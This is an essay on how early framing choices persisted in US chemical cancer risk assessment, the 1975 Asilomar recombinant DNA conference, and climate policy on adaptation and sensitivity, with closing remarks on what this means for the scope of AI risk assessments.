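American chemical regulation is a useful test because Congress put an early choice in writing. In 1958 it added the Delaney Clause, named after Representative James Delaney, to food law. *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?*, an article on food safety law, quotes the rule, under which no additive is safe if it is "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". The rule applied at any dose. Congress wrote no equivalent rule for additives that damage nerves or harm a fetus. Regulators could still reject those additives, but they first had to decide what dose was safe.

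They had a method for doing that, dating from the 1950s. *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (Rodricks, 2019) describes how federal authorities came to treat carcinogens differently over the two decades before the 1970s, as substances with no safe level of exposure.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened in December 1970 and soon moved against most uses of several major pesticides, including DDT, aldrin and dieldrin. According to Anderson, who wrote a history of American methods for assessing cancer risk, the agency had no internal procedures for assessing their risks at the time. In 1976 it adopted guidelines for suspected carcinogens, which required staff to judge how strong the evidence was that a chemical caused cancer and then estimate how large the risk might be.

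Other agencies were developing their own methods, and in 1977 several of them formed a group to coordinate. The group's premise was that agencies should evaluate carcinogens by common scientific principles, according to *Federal Regulation of Cancer-Causing Chemicals* from ACUS, a federal body that advises on administrative procedure. This is a coordination effect of the kind Arthur described, because an agency that used different principles would find it harder to use the others' work.

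In 1980, the Supreme Court gave the agencies another reason to quantify risks when it struck down a workplace limit on benzene, which causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had set the limit as low as technology allowed, without first showing that existing exposures posed a significant risk. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* says the ruling gave risk assessment a major push. The requirement to show significant risk was not limited to cancer, but the agencies already had methods for assessing cancer risk.

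Congress also paid for a study of how agencies should assess risk, which the National Research Council published in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, commonly called the Red Book. The council is the research arm of the National Academies, which advise the government on science. In its letter to the Food and Drug Administration, the council described the study's subject as policies on "carcinogens and other public health hazards".

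In practice the other hazards got much less space. The committee explained in the first chapter, the National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, that most of the report was about cancer because the congressional mandate had highlighted it and because it had dominated public concern. Experts rarely state in print that the wording of their mandate affected what they covered. But the committee gave the two reasons together, so nobody can tell whether a broader mandate would have led to a broader report.

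The Red Book divided risk assessment into four steps. Assessors decide whether a chemical can cause a harm, estimate how the harm varies with the dose, estimate how much of the chemical people encounter, and combine the results. Assessors could apply these steps to any harm, and agencies and expert committees widely adopted them. But the detailed guidance, including a list of the points at which an assessor has to make an assumption, was mostly about carcinogens.

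Assumptions can persist even without written rules. The National Academies committee pointed out that assessors may choose the same assumptions for substance after substance until a standard set emerges, much as judges build up common law. By then, many statutes also reflected Congress's interest in reducing exposure to carcinogens. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Identifying and Regulating Carcinogens* (1987) describes such laws on food additives, drugs, consumer products, workplaces, air, water, pesticides and more.

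### Two ways to calculate harm

For cancer, regulators generally assumed that no dose was completely safe and that a smaller dose meant a smaller risk. In a typical experiment, one group of rats or mice received the highest dose they could tolerate, a second group received half that, and a third received none. Assessors then fitted a curve to the tumour counts and extended it down to the doses people encounter.

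Estimating cancer risk at low doses from animal experiments involved a lot of guesswork. The largest experiment on record in 1983 used 24,000 animals, and researchers had designed it only to find the dose that raised the number of tumours by 1%, but regulators were often interested in risks as low as one in 100,000. Several curves fitted the animal data about equally well but gave very different answers at low doses. Still, each curve produced an estimate of how many people would get cancer.

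For other harms, regulators assumed a threshold dose below which no harm occurred. They took the highest dose at which animals showed no adverse effect and divided it by one or more safety factors to allow for uncertainty. The result was a "reference dose", and the agency tried to keep exposures below it. Officials could use it to check whether people's exposure was considered safe, but not to estimate how many would fall ill at higher exposures.

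Suppose a solvent gets into the drinking water of a million people. If it gives each person a one in 100,000 lifetime risk of cancer, officials can expect ten cases. Filters that cost $20 million would come to $2 million per case, which officials can compare with other ways of spending the money. The solvent also damages nerves, and people are drinking twice the reference dose. Officials know this is too much, but not whether it will injure two people or 2,000, so they have no figure for nerve damage to add to the ten cancers when they total the filters' benefits.

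Morgenstern (1987), the EPA's director of policy analysis, wrote in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* that staff typically calculated the cost per cancer case avoided for each new regulation. He added that some observers thought the agency's growing skill at quantifying health effects had led it to neglect things it couldn't quantify, such as the quality of ecosystems. In *Science and Decisions* (2009), a National Academies committee concluded that the use of different methods for cancer and other harms had left non-cancer effects "underemphasized", especially when agencies compared costs with benefits.

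Some harms other than cancer were neglected more than others. EPA published its *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (1986) alongside four other sets of guidelines, including one for chemicals that might harm development. None covered "systemic" harms, which included nerve damage, partly because EPA offices assessed these harms differently and their representatives had not agreed on a method. Guidelines for nerve damage followed in 1998, 22 years after the first ones for cancer.

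Hormonal effects were even harder to fit into existing testing. A chemical that imitates oestrogen could pass a cancer test and still affect fertility or a developing fetus, so regulators needed different tests to find it. The EPA had no programme to screen pesticides for hormonal effects until Congress required one in 1996.

Morgenstern also gave an insider's account of the feedback that path dependence requires. An existing programme builds up monitoring, engineering and toxicology data, which its managers use to justify more spending. Someone proposing a programme on a new problem struggles to make the case because there is little data yet. Morgenstern was writing about environmental programmes in general, not comparing cancer with other harms, but the same process could apply there too.

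The effect is strongest for untested chemicals. The 2009 committee found that assessors often left these chemicals out, which gave them "no weight in decision-making". At contaminated sites, a fairly short list of well-studied chemicals tended to determine the whole risk estimate. Similarly, cyberattacks are easier to include in an AI assessment than power concentration because researchers have ways to measure cyberattacks.

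### What the EPA's own experts ranked highest

In 1986 and 1987, about 75 EPA managers and experts compared 31 environmental problems. They split into four groups, for cancer, other health effects, ecology, and "welfare", meaning losses such as poor visibility and damage to buildings. The EPA published the results in *Unfinished Business* (1987).

The group on cancer had an accepted method, which was to treat all cancers as equivalent and estimate the number of cases. The group on other health effects had no comparable unit. Its members found 106 different effects among 50 chemicals, ranging from nasal irritation to emphysema and death. They invented a severity score and combined it with the number of people exposed and the ratio of their exposure to the reference dose. For pesticide residues on food, they had studied three of the perhaps 160 chemicals that might matter. They described their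 methods as rough and "probably non-replicable".

Even the experts whose task was to look beyond cancer were constrained by the existing data. A model suggested that radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, might cause about 200 serious cases of genetic damage and birth defects a year, which would have put it in the high-risk category. After a long argument, the group moved it down to medium, partly because there was so little data on it and partly because genetic damage is closely related to cancer, which was the other group's subject.

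Morgenstern compared the experts' rankings with the agency's priorities and with national opinion polls. The table shows some of the results.

| Problem | Experts' ranking of remaining risk | EPA effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Indoor air pollution other than radon | High for cancer and other health effects | Low | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for cancer and other health effects | Low | Low |
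| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for cancer and other health effects | Low | Medium |
| Accidental releases of toxic chemicals | High for non-cancer health effects | Low | High |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare, low for health | Low | Low |

Morgenstern concluded that the EPA's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the experts' estimates. Accidental releases were an exception, since the public worried about chemical plant accidents but the agency did little about them.

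A mismatch like this doesn't prove the EPA was spending its money badly. The experts ranked the risk that remained after existing controls, so a problem might rank low because the agency had worked hard on it. Morgenstern thought this was true of water pollution from factories, but not of hazardous waste, where the risk seemed low even without a long history of effort. The experts also didn't consider how easily the EPA could reduce each risk, and a large risk that nobody can do much about may not deserve more money.

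The table is poor evidence that a focus on cancer drew attention away from other harms. Indoor air, consumer products and workplace chemicals ranked high for cancer too, so an agency that cared mainly about preventing cancer would have worked on them more. The law is a better explanation, because the EPA had only weak or indirect powers over these three areas but detailed instructions from Congress about waste sites. It administered nine major statutes, and managers usually argued over small changes to each programme's budget without reviewing the programme as a whole.

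This is also lock-in, but the early choices that lasted were about where pollution came from, not which disease it caused. In EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), outside scientists who reviewed the comparison found little correlation between the resources the agency gave each problem and the relative risk it posed. They explained that Congress had passed a separate law as each problem became obvious, and the agency had set up programmes to match. They also recommended that the EPA give ecological risks as much importance as health risks. Members of the 1987 groups on ecology and welfare had already complained that these subjects got too little attention.

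Cancer's head start is clearer from what the experts could calculate than from the budget. Both health groups had to rank the same 31 problems in the same year, but only the cancer group had a standard method for doing so.

### The case for starting with cancer

An agency with little money and thousands of chemicals to examine had good reason to begin with cancer, a serious harm that it knew how to test for. In the early 1980s about one American in four could expect to get cancer, and people feared it more than most other illnesses. Scientists could count tumours, and animal tests had proved fairly reliable at identifying substances that cause them. Quick laboratory tests for genetic damage could flag suspect chemicals for further study.

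Public fear of cancer may also explain both the mandates and the research. If so, the Delaney clause and the Red Book reflected a priority the country already had, and cancer would have come first even if they had been worded differently.

Liebowitz and Margolis defend choices like this one more generally. They argue that if people did the best they could with the information they had, it makes no sense to call the result inefficient just because it looks wrong in hindsight. Pierson accepts that this is probably a fair standard for judging policymakers. But a historian wants to know whether the early choice caused what came later, and the standard doesn't settle that question.

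Despite the attention to cancer, officials also acted on some other harms. *Reducing Risk* lists smog and the lead in millions of children's blood among the problems that led Congress to pass environmental laws. The main worry about lead in children is brain damage. Officials could act without a count of tumours when the evidence was strong and the victims were children.

The defence is a less convincing explanation of the following decades. The EPA's air office was already estimating how many people would suffer various non-cancer effects from common air pollutants at different levels of exposure. Two other parts of the agency had models for making similar estimates for other chemicals. These methods were all controversial, and each covered about 100 chemicals at most, but they show that the agency could attempt such estimates when an office had a use for them.

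The non-cancer group also asked the EPA in 1987 to make general methods for assessing non-cancer harms "a high priority". In 2009 the National Academies committee was still asking for a consistent approach, which it considered scientifically feasible. Part of that delay was ordinary slowness, which affected work on cancer too. Major assessments of single chemicals could take more than ten years, and the one for trichloroethylene, a solvent linked to cancer, had been in progress since the 1980s.

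Putting cancer first was probably sensible in the 1970s. Keeping separate methods for so long is harder to justify, and path dependence plausibly explains part of it, along with the difficulty of the science. To test this more firmly, researchers would need to find a country that began with nerve damage or birth defects and see whether its cancer methods lagged behind.

### Children, hormones and a single method

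The Delaney clause was very hard to change. In 1988, when the clause was 30 years old, the EPA tried to relax restrictions on several pesticides because it considered their cancer risk trivial. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued and won. *Two Decades of Enhancing Children's Environmental Health Protection* recounts that the court decided only Congress could change the clause.

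In the same year, Congress responded to public worry about pesticides by asking the National Academy of Sciences whether children were more vulnerable than adults to residues in food. The Academy's 1993 report called for regulators to take account of children's different exposures and to improve their methods, and it did a lot to make policymakers aware of the subject. The new question about children brought attention and research money to a neglected group, just as earlier questions had for cancer.

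In 1996 Congress passed a compromise, the Food Quality Protection Act. It exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney clause, as industry wanted, and strengthened protection for children. It also told the EPA to develop a way to screen pesticides for oestrogen-like effects. *Failure to Launch*, an article on the screening programme, traces this requirement to hearings in 1993 at which scientists testified about chemicals that imitate hormones. Congress had changed the question quickly, but the EPA still had to develop the tests, choose the chemicals and find the staff. It issued its first orders for tests in 2009, 13 years after the law passed.

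The 2009 National Academies committee wanted to change how risk was calculated. It argued that the usual distinction between cancer and other harms was too simple, because carcinogens work in different ways and other harms don't necessarily have a safe threshold. Even if each person can tolerate some amount of a chemical, that amount varies from person to person. A small extra dose may harm people who are already ill or exposed to similar chemicals. The number of people harmed across a population can therefore rise steadily from very low doses, as regulators had long assumed for cancer.

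The committee therefore proposed a new kind of reference dose for both, which would show officials what percentage of the population was likely to face more than an acceptable risk and how confident the assessors were. The officials in the solvent example could then compare the nerve damage with the ten cancers when deciding about the filters. The committee also wanted officials, assessors and affected groups to agree on the questions before an assessment began. It observed that EPA guidance already recommended this, but that the agency's staff did it inconsistently.

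Change was slow. In 2021, 12 years later, the EPA took steps towards a unified method. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, welcomed them in *Finally—EPA takes steps to unify its approach* (2021), but it was still arguing against the assumption that every harm other than cancer has a safe threshold.

The Delaney clause still applies to food additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration relied on it to withdraw permission for the dye Red No. 3, which had caused cancer in male rats. The agency said the dye does this through a process that doesn't occur in humans, but the 1958 wording makes no exception for such cases.

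## Genetic engineering and climate change: two histories of early framing

Congress wrote its early choice about cancer into a statute, which is one reason it lasted. Two other early choices had less legal force, but critics say they steered debate for decades. In 1975 a group of molecular biologists decided what a conference on gene splicing would discuss, and around 1990 governments decided that climate policy would mainly mean cutting emissions.

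### Laboratory safety at Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. In 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

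By 1973 the technique had become much easier, and biologists at a conference in New Hampshire asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy put Berg in charge of a committee. In July 1974 the committee asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international meeting could consider the risks, and as far as anyone knows, they all did.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. The National Academy of Sciences sponsored it, and two federal agencies, the National Cancer Institute and the National Science Foundation, funded it, according to the academy's programme, *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975). Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) reports that Berg took suggestions for participants but drew up the final list alone. About 90 participants were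 American and about 60 came from 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists attended after promising to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) describes the conference's task as reviewing progress in the field and discussing "appropriate ways to deal with the potential biohazards". In practice, the participants had to decide whether to end the pause in experiments and how to do them safely.

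The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended matching containment to the estimated risk. The lowest of its four levels would require researchers to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench, while the highest would require them to work behind airlocks and shower on the way out. For riskier experiments, they would also use weakened bacteria and viruses that were supposed to be unable to survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying the genes for toxins, would be postponed.

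The organisers drafted this statement overnight and put it to the participants on the last morning. After hours of argument, only four or five people voted against it. One was James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the call for a pause. The next day an advisory committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

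### What the organisers set aside

On the first morning, David Baltimore, one of the organisers, announced that the meeting would not discuss weapons or the genetic engineering of people. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) quotes the historian Sheldon Krimsky's account of the announcement, in which Baltimore said that genetic engineering raised questions of values and politics that would confuse the technical discussion.

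The reasons given for excluding weapons vary. Berg told Grace that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that the organisers feared an alarmist reaction and used the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons as cover. In a letter to the American arms control agency three months after the meeting, Baltimore (1975) wrote that the organisers had been more concerned about public health. He also asked whether the treaty covered recombinant DNA, which suggests that the organisers were not confident that it did.

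The Soviet Union had signed the treaty but was planning secret weapons work with the new technique, and a discussion at Asilomar would probably not have stopped it. The conference did not entirely ignore military uses, since one of its working groups warned about them and recommended an international ban.

Commercial control was left off the agenda without any announcement. According to the summary statement, "serious problems may arise" from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, and the statement defers some experiments with more than ten litres of culture. But it treats scale as a safety problem and doesn't mention who would own the technique. Stanford had applied for a patent on it in November 1974, naming Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer as inventors, and both men were at Asilomar. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one early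 experiment both alarmed some scientists about public health and encouraged entrepreneurs. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), said that the meeting concentrated "on the means, not the ends".

Two of the organisers, Berg and Singer (1995), defended the agenda 20 years later in *The recombinant DNA controversy*. They wrote that leaving out ethics and law was "deliberate", partly because there was too little time and partly because the applications were so speculative. One of the few non-scientists at the meeting, in an account republished by the Genetic Literacy Project as *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), reports that participants at a reunion after 25 years agreed the meeting had succeeded only because the organisers limited the questions to safety.

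These people were judging their own success, but the record supports them on one point. They almost failed to agree even on the narrow question. The specialists distrusted one another's estimates, one participant shouted that the organisers had "prostituted" his group's report, and the organisers had doubted that there would be any agreement. Agreeing about eugenics in four days would have been much harder. Grace also mentions a later attempt at a similar process for stem-cell research, which apparently failed because the main disputes weren't scientific.

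The defence justifies a narrow agenda for one meeting, but it doesn't explain why the academy had no plan for a second meeting, with different guests, on the subjects the first left out. On the third day of the conference, Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, circulated a letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own and that the public had to take part. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

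### From containment rules to GM crops

The NIH published full guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. Laboratories had to follow them to receive NIH money, and companies generally followed them voluntarily. Donald Fredrickson was the agency's director by then, so his history of the conference is partly an account of his own work.

Outsiders soon objected to how the scientists had made the rules. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy "in private". The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted some research and created a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. Members of Congress drafted several bills to control the research, but none became law.

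The rules that directly answered the Asilomar question stayed at full strength for less than four years. The NIH began to relax them substantially at the end of 1978, after further work suggested that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to become dangerous. By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and millions of them had caused no documented harm to public health.

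Critics argue that the framing lasted much longer than the rules. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha say that the conference reduced the risks of genetic engineering to those that biologists knew best. A secure laboratory can stop a microbe from escaping, but it doesn't help with crops that farmers plant outdoors. The scientists had left deliberate release aside because they didn't think they could assess it reliably. When American officials began to approve such releases, campaigners had to sue to get the environmental reviews that existing law required.

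Jasanoff and colleagues also connect Asilomar to the Reagan administration's policy of regulating the products of genetic engineering under existing laws, with little oversight of the research that led to them. They interpret the later fight over genetically modified (GM) crops, which included boycotts, wrecked field trials and a World Trade Organization case, as the public reopening everything the conference had excluded.

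Berg and Singer make nearly the opposite complaint, that the early debate focused so much on the technique's novelty that agencies gave its products special scrutiny. A plant with one known genetic change could face stricter rules than a conventionally bred plant with many unknown ones.

Both complaints may be partly right, but they make it hard to say what kind of regulation Asilomar led to, and Europe's experience makes it harder. European biologists had attended the conference, and their governments had introduced similar containment rules. In 1990 the European Community adopted laws aimed at genetic engineering as a technique, including one on deliberate release. The same early question therefore preceded two quite different regulatory systems.

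The critics' account of the GM crop dispute has a similar weakness. Americans dominated the conference, yet American shoppers accepted GM food with far less protest than Europeans did. Europeans had a separate reason for distrust. In 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. GM soya arrived in Europe later that year.

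Susan Wright, a historian of science, gives more weight to money and institutions. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that social interests decided the rise and fall of controls in the United States and Britain, and that nobody had resolved the technical problems before the controls fell. Wright's earlier book, *Molecular Politics*, compares the two countries. Britain's advisory committee included trade unionists who represented laboratory workers, and from 1976 to 1978 British policy differed from American policy. Then worries about international competition grew, and both countries relaxed their controls. The comparison suggests that a committee's membership can change policy for a while, but that commercial pressure may override its influence.

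Wright also thinks the conference set a pattern by treating the issues as technical ones for biomedical researchers to settle. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) agrees that its real legacy is scientific self-regulation, which he says has created distrust. There is some evidence that the pattern lasted. In 2015 Berg and Baltimore were among the scientists who called for a pause in editing human genes that children would inherit, and the national academies planned a summit on the subject with Asilomar as a precedent.

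Human genetics, one of the excluded subjects, was back on the official agenda within about 15 years. By February 1990 the NIH committee that had begun with laboratory safety was considering an experiment that put altered genes into patients. Around the same time, James Watson set aside part of the Human Genome Project's budget for research on ethics and law. No comparable NIH committee ever considered who should own the technology, which had also been excluded.

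### The 2025 anniversary

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents returned to Asilomar for four days. According to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, the historian Luis Campos and the biologist Drew Endy convened the meeting with support from the Science History Institute. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* lists its five themes: pathogen research and biological weapons, AI combined with biotechnology, synthetic cells, the use of biotechnology beyond conventional limits, and how to frame the field's future.

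Weapons, which Baltimore had ruled out in 1975, came first on that list, and the last theme was about framing itself. But the broader meeting aimed for looser agreement. Participants wrote statements called "entreaties". According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, each needed the support of at least 10% of those attending, about 30 people. In 1975 nearly everybody accepted a single set of rules, and a government agency applied it the next day. This contrast is what Berg and Singer's defence would predict, but it isn't a fair test, because the organisers in 2025 may have wanted a range of views more than a set of rules.

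Adding subjects to the agenda did not satisfy everyone either. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports on an open statement that challenged the democratic legitimacy of any proposals from the meeting. The signatories objected to scientists regulating themselves, a problem that a longer agenda couldn't resolve.

### Cutting emissions and neglecting adaptation

Governments had much more control over the early questions about climate change. Two United Nations bodies set up the IPCC in 1988, and in December 1990 the General Assembly opened negotiations on a treaty. Governments signed the treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, in 1992. Its stated objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that prevents dangerous interference with the climate. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on rich countries' emissions.

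The convention put less emphasis on adaptation, which means adjusting to a changed climate with measures such as sea walls or drought-resistant crops. It requires countries to prepare for adaptation and rich countries to help vulnerable ones pay for it, but sets no target or timetable for either. In 1991 a group of small island states proposed an international fund to insure them against losses from rising seas. The final convention mentions insurance but did not create the fund.

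Many campaigners at the time regarded talk of adaptation as giving up. In *Earth in the Balance* (1992), Al Gore called belief in it "a kind of laziness". Governments of rich countries had a different motive for avoiding the subject, since admitting that poorer countries needed protection from climate change might lead to demands for compensation.

Roger Pielke, Gwyn Prins, Steve Rayner and Daniel Sarewitz criticized the neglect of adaptation in *Lifting the Taboo on Adaptation*, which *Nature* published in 2007. They gave three reasons for treating adaptation as seriously as cutting emissions. Past emissions had already made some warming unavoidable, and even steep cuts would take decades to noticeably affect the climate. People were becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to emissions, for example because more of them lived on coasts. And developing countries were asking for help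 with the damage.

Philippine officials had begun to worry about the sea in Manila Bay rising by one to three millimetres a year. Meanwhile, people were pumping out so much groundwater that the land was sinking by several centimetres a year or more. Anyone who asks only how greenhouse gases will affect flooding in Manila will miss most of the problem.

The convention's definition of climate change encourages this mistake, because it covers only change that people cause by altering the atmosphere. Suppose a coastal town needs a $10 million flood wall, and experts attribute a fifth of the flood risk to emissions. On a strict reading of the definition, a climate fund would owe the town $2 million, which isn't enough to build a wall that works. The town would have to find the other $8 million from aid budgets or its own taxes, and if it couldn't, the fund's money might achieve nothing.

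The finance figures fit the argument that adaptation came second. Governments agreed in 2001 to set up an Adaptation Fund under the Kyoto Protocol, but it didn't approve its first projects until 2010. Adaptation received 17% of the climate finance that rich countries provided or mobilised for poorer ones in 2016 ($10.1 billion of $58.5 billion) and 28% in 2022 ($32.4 billion of $115.9 billion), according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The UN Environment Programme, which counts only public money from abroad, put adaptation finance at $26 billion in 2023 and estimated that developing countries would need at least $310 billion a year by 2035.

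IPCC coverage changed earlier than the money did. The panel published technical guidelines on assessing impacts and adaptation in 1994, so its authors never ignored the subject. Its reports on impacts had one chapter wholly about adaptation in 2001 and one in 2007, then four in 2014. Yet governments didn't agree to update the 1994 guidelines until 2024. (Governments approve these outlines, so more chapters also meant that more governments wanted them.)

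Adaptation was most neglected for about 15 years after 1992, and it is still neglected to a lesser degree. It is less clear that the climate treaty's wording caused this. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so negotiators can set targets, compare countries and trade permits in a single unit. No such unit exists for comparing a sea wall in Bangladesh with a heat warning in Paris. Investors can also earn money from a solar farm, while a flood defence mainly prevents damage. Emissions cuts would probably have attracted more money even if the treaty had given both goals equal space.

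The figures also understate adaptation spending, because a city that raises its dykes or improves its drains may never report the cost as climate finance. An even split wouldn't necessarily be right, since deeper cuts in emissions reduce how much adaptation people will need. Pielke and colleagues accepted that emissions had to fall, but they objected that officials had treated adaptation as a cost of failing to cut them.

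### One temperature range for four decades

An early question and its answer also lasted in climate science. In 1979 the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences to check what computer models implied about carbon dioxide. Nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. They considered how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled, a quantity now called climate sensitivity.

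The more realistic models gave between 2 and 3.5°C of warming. Charney's group allowed for further error and settled on about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The definition left out slow changes, such as ice sheets shrinking over centuries. A single global average also couldn't show how rainfall would change in a particular country.

| Assessment | Estimated warming from doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
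| Charney's group, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5°C |
| IPCC, 1990, 1995 and 2001 | 1.5 to 4.5°C |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2 to 4.5°C |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5°C |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4°C |

In *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998), Jeroen van der Sluijs, Josée van Eijndhoven, Simon Shackley and Brian Wynne tried to explain why the numbers in the range had stayed the same for almost 20 years while the science behind them changed a great deal. The meaning of the range had also changed. Charney's group presented it as a best estimate with a probable error, while later assessors variously treated it as a summary of model results or as expert judgement.

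On their account, the range worked as an anchor. Modellers, economists and officials all used it, and each group could understand it somewhat differently without having to argue about it. A new range would have required a strong justification and might have made politicians think the science was unstable. The old range survived partly because so many people found it useful. A similar coordination effect kept American agencies using shared methods for cancer.

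Climate scientists have a simpler explanation, which is that the physics stayed uncertain. Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and clouds and ice change too. If *f* stands for the combined strength of these feedbacks, the total warming is roughly

1.2°C ÷ (1 − *f*)

With *f* at 0.2 the warming is 1.5°C, at 0.6 it is 3°C, and at about 0.73 it is 4.5°C. Even if years of research established that *f* lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the warming could still be anywhere from 2.4 to 4°C. The result is also lopsided, because a small error in *f* changes the warming more when *f* is high than when it is low. Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker made this point in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (2007).

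Most of the uncertainty came from clouds. In 1989 scientists at the British Met Office changed how their model represented clouds, and its estimate of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide fell from 5.2°C to 1.9°C. After seeing one model produce both estimates, a careful panel had good reason to keep a wide range.

The return to 1.5°C in 2013 can support either explanation. The IPCC lowered the bottom of the range in response to several studies of recent warming that pointed to lower values. But the new range exactly matched the one from 1979. The match is less surprising than it looks, because the panel rounded to the nearest half degree and had only a few plausible numbers to choose from.

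The way the range finally narrowed suggests that both accounts are partly right. In 2016 Bjorn Stevens and colleagues proposed asking what would have to be true for the sensitivity to be below 1.5°C or above 4.5°C, and whether the evidence ruled it out. Steven Sherwood, Mark Webb and colleagues followed up in 2020 by combining evidence from studies of individual feedbacks, temperature records since the 19th century, and ancient climates. They arrived at 2.6 to 3.9°C, and the IPCC's 2021 range is close to theirs. The newest models hadn't narrowed the range, since their results ran from 1.8 to 5.6°C. Scientists needed better data on clouds and past climates, but they also needed to rely less on the spread of model results.

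The climate case is a weak example of misdirected attention. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 3°C, the same as Charney's, so anyone who planned around the middle of the old range planned for about the right amount of warming. The wide range may have done some minor harm by giving people who wanted delay a low number to quote. Some scientists, including James Hansen, whose model was among those Charney's group examined, still think the new range is too low.

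### How strong the evidence is

| Case | What lasted | Best evidence that the early choice mattered | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | Scientists' leading role in setting the agenda | Baltimore announced the exclusions, and the NIH adopted the conference's rules within a day | Commercial pressure, and separate disputes about food |
| Adaptation | A small share of climate finance | The treaty's objective and definition favour cutting emissions | Emissions are easier to measure and to invest in |
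| Climate sensitivity | The range of 1.5 to 4.5°C | The numbers stayed the same while their meaning changed | Clouds remained hard to model |

The exclusions at Asilomar are beyond dispute, because the people responsible announced them and later defended them. The claim that they led to the disputes over GM crops 20 years later is much weaker. With climate sensitivity, the persistence is easy to see, but nobody has shown that it drew officials away from another risk. The neglect of adaptation is the best climate example of a question affecting attention and money, although researchers can't observe what would have happened under a different treaty. None of these three cases is as clear as the Delaney clause, which regulators still have to apply.

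### Why these cases can't show how often framing lasts

These histories are famous partly because an early choice seemed to last. In a hypothetical set of 100 assessments that began with a narrow question, the question might persist for decades in 20 and fade within a few years in the other 80. Historians might cover half of the lasting cases, because people still argue about them, but only one in 20 of the rest. A reader would find ten histories in which the framing lasted and four in which it didn't, and would conclude that early framing lasts about 71% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

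The political scientist Barbara Geddes described this problem in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Some scholars had looked mostly at fast-growing countries, such as South Korea and Taiwan, and concluded that repressing trade unions helped developing countries grow. When Geddes included slow-growing countries, the relationship largely disappeared.

Good records worsen the bias in which cases get studied. Wright says that genetic engineering may be the best documented technology ever to come from a laboratory. The Asilomar organisers taped their sessions and academics archived their letters, so anyone can compare three explanations for leaving out weapons. A meeting with the same exclusions but no recordings would have attracted fewer historians.

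Hindsight also affects which omissions people notice. Critics fault Asilomar for leaving out crops, patents and weapons because those subjects became important. The organisers also left out many subjects that never mattered, and nobody blames them for that. They spent most of their time on a danger that turned out to be very small, though they couldn't have known this then.

A better study would start from a complete list, such as every report the National Academy of Sciences began in 1975. Researchers would record what each mandate excluded before looking at what happened next. They could then count how many excluded subjects stayed neglected and compare them with subjects the same reports included. Until someone does this, the histories can show how an early question might persist, but not how likely that is for AI.

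### What carries over to AI

Asilomar resembled AI assessments in some ways. Berg helped frame the question and chose the participants, much as AI100's standing committee does. The organisers were also experts in the technology, and their careers depended on work on it continuing. In 2015 Grace thought this was a difference between the two fields, since AI researchers then rarely led action on AI risk. That difference has become much smaller now that Bengio leads one international assessment and co-chairs the other.

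The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* left autonomous weapons to "other fora", much as the Asilomar organisers reportedly left germ warfare to a treaty. But Baltimore did write to ask whether the treaty applied. For each subject it excludes, an AI panel could name the body it expects to deal with it, ask that body whether it covers the subject, and publish the reply.

Power concentration might remain neglected even if a mandate mentioned it, as happened with climate adaptation, because it also lacks an obvious unit of measurement.

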